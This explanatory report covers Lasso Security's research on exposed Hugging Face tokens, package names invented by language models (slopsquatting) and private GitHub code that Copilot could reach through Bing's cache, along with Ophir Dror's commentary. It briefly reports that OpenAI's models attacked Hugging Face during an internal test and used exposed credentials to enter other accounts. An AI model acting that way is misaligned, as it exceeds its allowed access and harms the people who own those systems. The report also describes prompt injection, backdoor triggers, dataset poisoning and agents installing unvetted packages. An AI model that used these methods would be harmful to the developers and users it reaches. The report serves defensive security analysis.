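# Lasso Security's research disclosures and how Ophir Dror presents them

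## Who is Ophir Dror, and what part did he play in Lasso's disclosures?

Lasso Security is an Israeli company that sells security software for generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Ophir Dror is one of its four founders and its chief product officer. Between December 2023 and February 2025, Lasso published three pieces of security research. The first was about leaked access keys for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The second was about nonexistent software packages that language models recommend, and the third was about code that Microsoft Copilot could still reproduce after the code's owners had made it private.

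Dror spoke publicly for Lasso about the Copilot finding. The other two pieces carry the name of Lasso researcher Bar Lanyado, and Dror has made no known statement about either.

### The company and its founders

Before Lasso, Dror and its chief executive, Elad Schulman, built and sold Segasec, which worked on preventing phishing (fraudulent messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords). They met while Schulman was at the software firm OpTier and left to start Segasec, according to CTech's late-2024 profile *The Wiz of GenAI security?*. The American company Mimecast bought Segasec in 2019 for $50 million. Segasec's first hire, Lior Ziv, is now Lasso's chief technology officer, and Lasso Security's *Get to know Lasso* lists Yuval Abadi, the fourth founder, as chief operating officer. A speaker biography from CyberRisk Alliance also includes an unnamed startup in Dror's career,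 which aimed to manage and visualise people's interactions with generative AI.

The four started Lasso in June 2023. Its software sits between an organisation and the models it uses. When the company launched publicly that November with $6 million in funding, Schulman told VentureBeat that the system intercepts and logs what employees and programs send to a model and what comes back. If something looks wrong, Schulman said, the system blocks it or issues a warning. Schulman had in mind cases such as an employee about to upload a salary spreadsheet to ChatGPT. Lasso also sells protection for the chatbots and agents that its customers build. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions.

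No outlet had reported a sale of Lasso by early December 2026. Dror still held the same post that September, when the company announced $30 million in new funding. SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026) put Lasso's total funding at more than $37 million and named BMW, eToro, Fiverr and the US Department of Homeland Security among its customers. Lasso reported revenue growth of more than 500% in twelve months but gave no revenue figure. The growth started from a low base, since CTech had put the company's sales at nearly $1 million in late 2024. Lasso Security (2026) announced in February that Dean Sysman, a co-founder of the security company Axonius, had joined its board.

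### The terms, in one example

Suppose a developer at a small clinic writes a program to sort incoming letters and keeps the code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The code is in a repository, which contains a project's files and their history. A repository can be public, so anyone can read it, or private, so only people with permission can.

The program sorts using a language model that the clinic keeps in a private repository on Hugging Face. To download the model, the program must present an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on behalf of an account. Anyone who has the token can download the clinic's private model if it has read permission, and can also replace the model if it has write permission. Developers often paste tokens into their code because that is the quickest way to get a program running. If the code then goes into a public repository,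 anyone can find the token by searching for it.

The letters arrive as PDF files, and the developer would rather not write a PDF reader from scratch. So the developer installs a package, which is reusable code that someone else has written and put in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Installing one takes a single command, which fetches whatever the registry holds under the package's name, and attackers can exploit this. If the developer asks a chatbot which package to use and it produces a plausible name that nobody has ever registered (a package hallucination), an attacker who has noticed can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. The clinic may also have its own internal package, called "clinic-tools", say. An attacker can then publish a different "clinic-tools" on the public registry and hope that the clinic's systems install that one by mistake.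 Security people call this dependency confusion.

All of these can lead to a supply chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a victim through a component the victim trusts. An attacker who tampers with the model or the package can reach the clinic without breaking into it, and everyone else who downloads the same component gets the tampered version too.

If the developer accidentally makes the repository public one afternoon and then makes it private again, anyone who visits its GitHub address gets a "not found" error. But Bing, Microsoft's search engine, may have stored a copy of the page in its cache while it was public, and that copy can remain available after the repository is private again. Lasso calls such leftovers "zombie data", meaning data that its owner believes is private or deleted but that other people can still reach.

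A chatbot could repeat the clinic's code for either of two reasons, and each needs a different fix. The page might have been in the model's training data. In that case, training has already adjusted the model's internal numbers in response to the page, and deleting it afterwards doesn't change the model. Or the chatbot might use retrieval, which means it searches when the user asks a question, fetches the stored copy of the page, and gives the text to the model along with the question. Deleting the stored copy leaves a retrieval system with nothing to fetch.

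The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security news, mistakenly presented Lasso's Copilot finding as a story about the training data of GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for writing code. Lasso had tested Microsoft Copilot, the general chat assistant, and traced the exposed code to Bing's cache.

### Who wrote and said what

Lanyado is the only author named in the post *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (2023), and TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributed the written findings to Lanyado. Dror was probably away while Lanyado did the work. Lanyado dated the research to November 2023, and the post was published on December 4. Schulman told CTech that the army had drafted Dror into reserve duty when war broke out in October 2023 and that Dror "disappeared for four months", which would cover the whole project.

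The package research is even more clearly Lanyado's, because it began before Lanyado worked at Lasso. Lanyado wrote the March 2024 post, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, in the first person and describes the research as a continuation of work done about six months earlier at Vulcan Cyber, another security company. Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface* also names Lanyado as the author. Lasso's founders did know the idea early, but it was Schulman, not Dror, who explained it to VentureBeat at the company's launch, four months before the post appeared.

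The Copilot research is harder to attribute. Lasso Security's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) lists no author in the copy held by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The text uses "we" and "our research team" throughout, so crediting the post to Dror or to Lanyado would be a guess.

Lasso Security's press release, *Lasso Uncovers Sensitive Private GitHub Repositories from Fortune 500 Companies found Exposed* (2025), quotes Dror by name. He warns companies about "any data leaving their network, even if public only momentarily", and Lanyado, in a separate quotation, urges them to "protect and sanitize outgoing data streams". Both phrases also appear in the same short paragraph of advice in the unsigned post. Somebody at Lasso either split that paragraph between two speakers or built it from their two remarks. Either way, Dror's quotation is better read as the company's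 position, which he endorsed, than as something he came up with in an interview.

Dror's version differs from the post in one way. In the post, Lasso expects search engines and AI companies to take in such data "for future training purposes", while Dror leaves out training and calls the data "permanently accessible". CTech's *Microsoft Copilot flaw exposes thousands of private GitHub repositories* then printed Dror's version in quotation marks but changed "LLM engines" (LLM stands for large language model) to "AI engines".

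Dror is not known to have discussed the token or package findings in any talk, interview or post. Such a discussion may exist, since Dror speaks at many events and recordings are hard to search. The description of a July 2025 webinar with Dror, Lasso Security's *Securing the Future* (2025), lists prompt injection, data leakage and compliance as topics but doesn't mention either finding.

The nearest thing is an article Dror signed with Lanyado, *Top MCP Security Risks* (2025). It lists ten threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Supply chain attacks come first. Dror and Lanyado describe malicious packages with names that resemble legitimate ones, packages that exploit common spelling mistakes, and dependency confusion. They do not mention names made up by a model, which were the subject of Lanyado's 2024 post.

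Lasso's team page describes Dror as driving the company's research, and a chief product officer may well help choose what researchers look into. This suggests that Dror had some influence over the programme, but it doesn't justify attributing Lanyado's statements to Dror.

### How Dror sees AI risk

Dror's own statements are mostly about how companies should use models. CTech's *AI can go off track* quotes Dror telling a 2025 conference held by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist that the "number one thing" to remember about an AI tool is that "this is a statistical machine". A language model picks its words according to probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Dror concluded that companies should check everything they send to such a system and everything they receive from it, and should know where the data goes. Dror added that any workflow with several stages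 can go off track along the way.

The advice is sensible, but unpredictability is only part of the reason for it. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would need just as much checking. The advice about what a company sends has little to do with statistics, because a confidential file is exposed once it reaches the wrong server, however the model there behaves.

The fullest statement is a January 2025 article, *New Challenges for AppSec* (Dror, 2025). Dror begins with ordinary software, in which a developer writes rules of the form "if X, then Y" and can test each one. An application built on a language model depends instead on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language. Users also write to the model in plain language, so they can try to override those instructions through prompt injection, for example by telling the model to ignore them and hand over credentials.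 Dror also considers system prompts weak because anyone who sees one can understand it, and because the data scientists who write them often have no security background. The suggested remedies include treating prompts as strictly as code, limiting what users can enter, and monitoring the application while it runs.

Dror also thinks much of the industry is "fixated on data leakage" when the more pressing concern is manipulation, in which an attacker changes what the application does. The attacker could run up the owner's computing bill, for example, or get a transaction approved that the system should have refused.

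Dror's ranking of manipulation above data leakage is less well supported than his description of the attacks. He offers no incidents or figures for it, and his article's first example of manipulation is an attacker who makes a model reveal proprietary data, which is also a form of leakage. Schulman had recently ranked them the other way round, telling CTech that the main threat is often employees who disclose sensitive information by accident. The timing is also awkward, because Lasso had already reported the Copilot exposure to Microsoft when Dror's article came out, and seven weeks later he was warning about leaked data in the press. None of this makes manipulation a minor problem, but Dror hasn't shown that it is the larger one.

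By the spring of 2025, Dror was writing about AI agents. In *RSAC 2025 Recap*, written after RSAC, a large annual security conference, Dror (2025) wrote that without the right security "autonomy becomes an attack surface". Dror divided the work into securing use, which covers the tools employees have and what they send to them, and securing development, which covers the permissions a company's own agents hold and what happens when they "go off-script".

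Dror also spoke in *Why MCP Agents Are the Next Cyber Battleground*, a webinar for OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The event page describes agents that use the protocol as "the next major attack vector" and lists topics including malicious instructions planted in an agent's memory and one agent contaminating another. The description is unsigned, and Dror was one of four speakers. Lasso published an article with the same title by Oxenberg (2025), a data scientist at the company who also spoke at the event. The article's claims, such as that human oversight of agents "doesn't scale", are Oxenberg's.

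### Lasso's commercial interest

Lasso sells protection against the risks it publicises. At the Calcalist conference, after the advice to check everything, Dror described Lasso as a layer that "sits in the middle" and does the checking. The Copilot press release closes with a paragraph on the company's products, and Lasso's product page *Secure GenAI Chatbots Conversations* cites its own package research as a reason to worry.

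The overlap is clearest in what Dror said in September 2026, when Lasso launched LEAP, a filter for AI traffic that runs on ordinary processors. Many companies screen that traffic with a second language model. Dror objected that having agents oversee other agents is great "unless you are the one paying the bill" (Mitchell, 2026, *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m*). Cost is a fair objection when a system handles millions of prompts, but it is also the argument for buying LEAP. LEAP's speed figures come from Lasso's own tests, and Lasso still uses its own language model for the small share of decisions that need judgement.

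An interest like this gives a company reasons to look for alarming results, describe them in strong words and recommend the kind of remedy it sells. It does not make the results false. An account's owner can check whether a token opens it, so Lasso's wording deserves more suspicion than its tests. Lanyado called the number of exposed tokens "unprecedented", while SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* pointed out that leaked secrets have long been a concern for code-hosting sites and security researchers.

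It also matters whether anyone outside the company can dispute a claim. In the three disclosures, Lasso named Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta, Google and others, all of which could have disputed a false claim about their own systems. In its 2026 marketing, Lasso said its team had extracted every patient record from a global healthcare provider and had been able to alter prescriptions. It did not name the provider, so there was no identified company to dispute the claim.

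## What did the exposed Hugging Face tokens give access to?

In November 2023, Lanyado searched for Hugging Face tokens that developers had left in public files and found 1,681 that still worked. Most gave read access only. A small share let the holder change what organisations published, including some, such as Meta, whose models had millions of downloads.

### How Lasso found and checked the tokens

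Hugging Face user tokens all start with the same few characters, so an ordinary code search will find them. Lanyado searched both GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub had about 2,400 matches but would display only the first 100, so Lanyado ran many narrower searches. Hugging Face's search tool also returned strings that only resembled the one requested, so Lanyado adjusted the method and scanned again.

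Because tokens in old code may no longer work, Lanyado checked each one with "whoami", a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner. For a working token, the service returned the owner's name and email address, the token's permissions, and the owner's organisations (shared accounts for companies or research groups). Lanyado used this information to list the models and datasets each owner could reach, and to warn the owners by email.

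Because of this check, the count doesn't depend on Lasso's judgement of what looks like a token. But it covers only two sites in a single month, so any tokens leaked elsewhere would add to the total.

### Reading and writing

The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, VMware and Hugging Face itself. Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 (39%) had write permission. Lanyado adds that 77 of those, less than 5% of all the tokens, had it for "various organizations". The other 578 could presumably change only their owners' personal repositories.

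SecurityWeek reported this correctly, but several other news reports got it wrong. TechTarget wrote that 655 organisations' tokens had write permission. Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* mentioned 655 accounts just after 723 "corporate accounts", as if the first number were part of the second. The Register reported write permission "in the vast majority of cases (655)", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Exposed Hugging Face API Tokens Offered Full Access To Meta's Llama 2*. The Register's reporter may have divided 655 by 723, which gives 91% but compares people's tokens with organisations.

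The Register also took the 77 to be organisations, but Lanyado seems to mean tokens. On either reading, 655 is about eight times the number of organisations that were open to tampering.

Read permission was enough to download private models. Lanyado counted more than 10,000 that Lasso could "steal" (the quotation marks are Lanyado's), associated with over 2,500 datasets, and documents the download of one. OWASP's list of the top risks for language models already included "Model Theft". Lanyado proposed widening that entry to "AI Resource Theft" because nobody was talking about stolen datasets.

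The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets, which people were downloading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. An attacker could have used this access to attempt data poisoning, altering the examples in a dataset so that models trained on it learn something the attacker wants. A victim might never connect a model's odd behaviour with a dataset downloaded months earlier.

### What an attacker could have done to Llama 2

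Lanyado reported that the tokens gave full read and write access to the accounts of three organizations that publish well-known models: Meta (Llama 2), the research collaboration BigScience Workshop (Bloom), and the non-profit research group EleutherAI (Pythia). An attacker could have used this access for a supply chain attack, offering altered files under a model's usual name and web address.

Some models are stored in pickle, a Python file format that can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a tampered model could take over the computer that loads it. Safetensors, a newer format that had become the usual one on Hugging Face by the time of the study, prevents this by storing only the model's numbers. But an attacker could still change those numbers, for example so that the model behaved normally until its input contained a particular phrase.

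To prove the access was real, Lanyado searched Meta's Llama account for a model called "test" and found none. Lanyado then created a repository with that name, and it appeared in the next search. So an outsider with a leaked token could publish under Meta's name. Lanyado did not demonstrate a change to Llama 2 itself, which would have been reckless because people were using the model. The evidence that such a change was possible comes from the permissions that Hugging Face's own system reported.

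The title of Lanyado's post says the leak left "millions" of users vulnerable, but this claim is less well supported. The post bases it on download counts, and one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Tampering would also have reached only those who downloaded the model between the change and its discovery.

Lanyado reports no malicious use of the tokens. This is only mildly reassuring, because Lasso could see what the tokens permitted but not Hugging Face's records of who had used them.

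### Retired tokens that still worked

The study also uncovered a flaw in Hugging Face's own system. The company had once issued tokens that belonged to an organisation rather than to a person. It had announced that it was retiring them, and its Python library, the code that most developers use to connect to the site, refused to log in with one. (SecurityWeek placed the retirement during Lasso's investigation, but in Lanyado's account Hugging Face had already announced it.)

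But the library runs on the user's own computer, where the user can edit it. Lanyado made small changes to the login function and found that Hugging Face's servers still accepted the old tokens for reading, though not for writing. Lanyado used one of them to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the flaw after Lasso reported it.

This was arguably worse for the affected organisations than an ordinary leak, because a company that had read the announcement could reasonably have assumed that an old token in its public code was now harmless.

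### Were the users or Hugging Face at fault?

Lasso contacted the people and organisations whose tokens it had found. According to Lanyado, Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others revoked their tokens and removed them from their code the day they heard. The Register reported that Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI fixed the problem soon after Lasso told them.

In a statement that Techzine attributed to chief executive Clement Delangue, Hugging Face said it had cancelled every token Lasso detected. It said the exposure resulted from "users posting their tokens" on Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites. In the fuller text that TechTarget printed, the company also promised finer control over what tokens could do, detection of malicious behaviour, and work with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

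Lanyado wrote that Hugging Face and similar sites "aren't taking active actions" to protect exposed tokens, and that Hugging Face should constantly scan for them, then cancel them or warn their owners. GitHub already cancelled its own tokens when they appeared in public repositories. Lanyado's criticism was a little too strong, since Techzine noted that Hugging Face could already notify users about tokens at risk of exposure. But those notifications weren't enough, because 1,681 working tokens were public.

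Delangue was right about how the tokens got out. Developers had pasted them into public code, a mistake no platform can entirely prevent, and nobody had broken into Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had decided how much damage a leaked token could do. A write token carried all of its owner's write access, including access to any organisation the owner belonged to, so a token leaked in a personal project could expose an employer's models.

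Hugging Face was also in the best position to find the leaks, given that a start-up less than six months old had found them using two search boxes. Users had no part in the flaw with the retired tokens, which Hugging Face had told everyone had been discontinued. The leaks were mostly the users' fault, but Hugging Face bears a good part of the blame for how far they reached and how long they lasted.

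### Hugging Face's token controls since 2023

Hugging Face has since adopted much of what Lanyado asked for, though the strongest protection goes to paying customers. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes scanning all repositories and changes for passwords and tokens with a program called TruffleHog. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, TruffleHog tests whether each secret it finds works, and if it does, Hugging Face emails the person who uploaded it. Users can switch these emails off.

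Hugging Face completely removed organisation tokens in 2024, after a security incident in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. SecurityWeek quoted the company as also planning to retire "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future", but in August 2026 Hugging Face's *User access tokens* still listed both, with the same broad access as before.

The alternative is a fine-grained token, which its owner can restrict to, say, reading one model. If that token leaks, whoever finds it can read only that model. Hugging Face recommends that companies use only fine-grained tokens in working products. In July 2026 it made them quicker to set up by adding ready-made sets of permissions, which it announced in *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). One of these sets is "Full Access", so a fine-grained token can still give broad access.

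An organisation can also refuse its members' broad tokens, or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained one. Both options require a paid plan, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, and the default setting accepts every kind of token. Avoiding lasting tokens altogether may be better. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced a way for automated build systems to publish models without storing a token (*Changelog*, 2026). The system proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a token that soon expires.

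Anyone who finds a stranger's token can now also have it cancelled by submitting it to Hugging Face, which says it disables the token at once and emails the owner. With a tool like this, Lasso could have disabled all 1,681 user and organisation tokens that the service recognised, without waiting for anyone to answer an email.

Tenable (2025), a security company, found a Hugging Face token with extensive permissions in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source project for models that handle images and text. The maintainers didn't respond, so Tenable could only propose a change to the code and advise people to distrust everything from three Hugging Face organisations until someone fixed the problem.

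In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes a much larger search in 2026. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, set out to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face, and about 670,000 of some 815,000 scans completed successfully. The scans found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. The total is lower than Lasso's 1,681, but this doesn't show that exposure has fallen, because Lasso also searched code repositories, while Truffle searched only datasets.

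About 700 of the 787 had first leaked elsewhere, and a dataset's creators then scraped them along with other public text. Hugging Face cancels a token automatically only when it belongs to an Enterprise customer and appears in a public repository or storage area on the site. Other owners get at most an email, and Ayrey says many of the secrets in the scan still worked because nobody had acted on the warning.

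In a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face itself, the intruder got in through a malicious dataset rather than a leaked user token, then stole the company's service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but the company replaced the affected credentials and advised all users to replace their tokens. OpenAI (2026) later said its models had carried out the attack during an internal test and had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

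### How common leaked AI credentials have become

Exposed Hugging Face tokens are a small part of a larger problem with leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, up 81% in a year. Leaked secrets of all kinds rose 34%, to 28.65 million, which was slower than the 43% growth in public commits. Leaks of AI credentials grew almost twice as fast as commits.

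Coding assistants may be contributing to leaks of secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the changes that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared with 1.5% across public GitHub. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since a person still decides what to publish. The difference may also partly reflect which people and projects use the tool.

Large AI companies make the same mistake. Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI businesses, and found confirmed leaks at 65% of them. One company's Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*.

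GitGuardian, Wiz and Truffle, like Lasso, all sell security products. Their totals aren't comparable because each company searched different places and counted different things. All three agree that leaked secrets often keep working after the leak is found. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed were working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

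## Can attackers exploit software packages that AI models invent?

Yes, an attacker can register the name of a nonexistent package that a language model keeps recommending, then choose what people install when they follow the recommendation. Lanyado did this twice with harmless packages. It is much less clear how many victims a real attack would have. The best-known figure is 30,000 downloads of an empty package, but many of those may have come from people who never asked an AI anything.

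### How the attack works

To find names, the attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions and checks whether each package it recommends exists in the registry. Once the attacker registers a missing name, the install command works for the next person who gets the same recommendation. That person sees no error message to raise suspicion, and malicious code can run during installation.

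Security researchers call this slopsquatting, from "slop" (careless AI output) and typosquatting, the older trick of registering likely misspellings of popular packages. A slopsquatter can get names by asking a public chatbot, while a typosquatter has to wait for a typing mistake and an attacker using dependency confusion needs the name of a company's internal package.

Lanyado described the technique in June 2023, while at Vulcan Cyber, in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023). Lanyado asked GPT-3.5 popular "how to" questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and requested more packages each time. GPT-3.5 recommended at least one unpublished package for more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which uses the npm registry, and for more than 80 of 227 questions about Python. Those add up to 428 questions, but Lanyado later wrote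 in a post for Lasso that there were 457 and that almost 30% of them produced an invented package.

Lanyado then simulated an attack. ChatGPT had recommended an npm package called "arangodb" for connecting to the ArangoDB database, but no such package existed. Lanyado published one under that name that reported the name of any computer that installed it. Playing the victim in a second conversation, Lanyado asked a similar question, got the same recommendation, installed the package and received the report. This showed that each step worked but didn't test whether a stranger would install the package.

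### The 2024 study

In March 2024, Lanyado, who had by then joined Lasso, repeated the test with four models and questions about Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby. The models had a standing instruction to say when they didn't know an answer, which should have made them invent fewer packages.

| Model | Invented packages | Repetition of the same name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 13.6% |
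| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14.0% |
| Coral (Cohere) | 29.1% | 24.2% |

These models are now long out of date, and the size of the study is uncertain. Lanyado reports collecting 2,500 questions, keeping only the "how to" ones, and ending up with 47,803. Filtering can't increase the number of questions, and the post doesn't explain the discrepancy. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* gives the figure as 2,500, while Dark Reading gives it as "almost 48,000".

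The repetition figures matter most to an attacker, because a name that a model invents only once is useless. Lanyado picked 20 questions that had produced an invented package on the first attempt and asked every model each question 100 times. If "repetitiveness" means what it seems to, GPT-4 gave the same false name about one time in five. That would be often enough for an attacker if thousands of developers ask about the same task, though 20 questions is a small sample. Lanyado also told Dark Reading that the same names came back when the questions were worded quite differently.

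The four models had 215 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of several companies' products at once.

However, attackers couldn't use many of the invented names. Go has no central registry and identifies packages by their web addresses, often on GitHub. The models tended to invent a repository under a username or domain that somebody already owned, so an outsider couldn't create it. A newer paper, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), also found that more than half of the GitHub addresses that models generated for Go packages were invented. .NET has a central registry, but it reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google" for their owners, and many of the invented names began with a reserved prefix.

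### Who downloaded huggingface-cli?

One of the invented Python packages was "huggingface-cli". According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ChatGPT produced it when asked how to upload a model to Hugging Face. Lanyado registered the name and uploaded an empty package.

Security companies and automated systems download new packages to inspect them, which inflates download counts. To estimate by how much, Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package called "blabladsa123", which nobody would install on purpose. In three months, huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered "authentic". Lanyado searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended huggingface-cli. The installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included it.

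SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* reported that the 30,000 downloads were "based on AI recommendations", but the experiment doesn't show that. The dummy package helps to separate scanners from other downloaders, but it can't show where they got the name.

People could have found the name "huggingface-cli" without a chatbot. At the time, it was the command for running Hugging Face's own tool, which came in a package called "huggingface_hub". Anyone who had seen the command could easily have guessed that the package had the same name. By 2025, Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac and Linux, offered the genuine tool under exactly that name, according to its *brew install huggingface-cli* page. Other people could have copied the instruction from Alibaba's project, and it isn't known whether its author got the name from a chatbot.

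Download counts also don't show how many people installed a package. Many companies have automated systems that reinstall every package a project lists each time somebody changes the code, so a single mistaken line can produce hundreds of downloads. The dummy package couldn't correct for this because no project would have listed it.

A better control would have been a few equally plausible package names that models did not recommend. If those had attracted far fewer downloads, AI advice would have been the most likely explanation. Without that comparison, the experiment is weak evidence that AI made the name dangerous. It is still good evidence that the name was dangerous, because a malicious package would have reached the same computers whatever led people to it.

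### A larger study found lower rates

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough early measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, a peer-reviewed study published at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript, prompting them with Stack Overflow questions and with programming tasks that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples and 2.23 million package recommendations. Of those recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for invented packages, with 205,474 different names.

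The commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their packages on average, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4's rate was 4.05% and GPT-3.5's was 5.76%, about a quarter to a sixth of what Lanyado had found. (Spracklen and colleagues swap Lanyado's figures for the two models when they make this comparison, but it hardly affects the result.)

Much of the gap may come from what each study counted. Spracklen and colleagues divided the number of invented packages by the number of all recommended packages. Lanyado's percentages, according to Dark Reading, were shares of conversations, in each of which Lanyado asked for one package and then ten more. If each of those eleven had a 4.05% chance of being invented, about 37% of conversations would contain at least one, which is more than the 24.2% Lanyado reported for GPT-4. This rough check suggests that the results don't contradict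 each other, though invented packages probably cluster in difficult questions and the two studies used different languages and prompts.

Spracklen and colleagues' results on repetition are more favorable to attackers than Lanyado's. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore repeat a question a few times and keep only the names that recur.

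Spracklen and colleagues also found that only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names they examined belonged to deleted packages. This counts against Lanyado's 2023 suggestion that ChatGPT might be recommending packages that had existed when its training data was collected but had since disappeared. Few of the invented names were misspellings, either. About 13% were within two characters of a real name, while nearly half differed by six or more.

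Spracklen and colleagues chose not to register any of the invented names. They thought doing so would mislead people and waste the registry's resources, and might break its rules. This was reasonable, but it means their study measures how often models invent names that an attacker could register, not how many developers would install a package with one of those names.

### Newer models still invent packages

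Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen's prompts to five models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages these models mentioned were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their responses contained at least one invented package. Newer models have come out since.

The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in the earlier study (3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo), so two years of progress seem to have made little difference. The comparison is loose, though, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model to list the packages a task or piece of code required, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and the lines of code that load packages.

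Those lines can mislead because a Python package may have one name for installing and another for use in code, so Churilov's earlier drafts counted some correct code as an invention. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The corrected set still contains 104 names that all five models invented.

The large drop since 2024 is among open models. DeepSeek V3.2 had an invention rate of 4.8%, close to its commercial rivals. But it is far bigger than the open models in the earlier study, and people still use small ones on their own computers. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested local coding models and found invention rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts written to make them invent packages. The routine figure is the better guide to the danger because an attacker can't choose what the victim asks.

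Churilov didn't test coding agents, which can look a package up before they install it. Spracklen and colleagues found that retrieval helps. When they gave one open model a list of relevant real packages with each question, its rate of invented packages fell from 26% to 13%. But an agent may also install a package without anyone reading its name first.

### Has anyone carried out the attack?

Churilov's data contains the closest thing to a confirmed case. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, 25 had an owner by early November. One was an npm package containing malware, which npm removed. It is unknown whether the attacker got the name from a model, and Churilov identifies no victims. Most of the other new owners had published packages whose contents Churilov didn't inspect, and some may be researchers or legitimate developers.

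Churilov also accidentally left a list of the names that all five models invented in a public repository for six months, where any attacker could have used it. About 1% of those names were registered, the same share as for unpublished names. That is mildly reassuring, but this unplanned test was so small that it could only have detected a rise to about 10% or more.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed. Ordinary typosquatting could explain this overlap. More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package, and a typosquatter might well choose such names without consulting a model.

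The same doubt applies to "unused-imports", a malicious npm package that the security vendor Xygeni presents as a real case of slopsquatting in *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026). DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* instead describes it as a trap for developers who confuse it with the genuine "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", a mistake people can make without AI. Xygeni says the package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, but by then npm had placed the name under a security hold, which normally means that a harmless placeholder replaces the malware.

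"react-codeshift", which blends the names of two real tools, is a better example of how AI can spread a false name. The security company Aikido found it in a set of instructions for coding agents. Aikido guesses that an AI wrote the instructions and nobody tested them. Other developers copied them until the name was in 237 repositories, and somebody translated them into Japanese. In January 2026, Aikido's researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. The package then got a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions. Lanyado's huggingface-cli averaged more than 300 a day.

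Agents will also install a new package because a website mentions it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found unclaimed names in files that 120 domains publish for AI agents to read. The researchers registered a name, and a Fortune 500 company's agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The agent found this name in documentation rather than inventing it, but the last step of the attack is the same. Researchers have also used invented names to get AI assistants to run an attacker's code, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

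So the attack works, and at least one malicious package has appeared under a name that models invent. But none of these cases has an identified victim who installed malware because a model made up the package's name.

### What registries and model makers have done

Registries block some of the names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team the shared list, which then had more than 100 Python names, the team replied that its existing rules left 41 of them open to registration. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware, judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Some of the rest used a prefix that only members of the organisation that owns it can publish under.

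Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, and opening an account requires only an email address. Reporting the problem can also be difficult. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site redirected them to an unsuitable bug-bounty programme.

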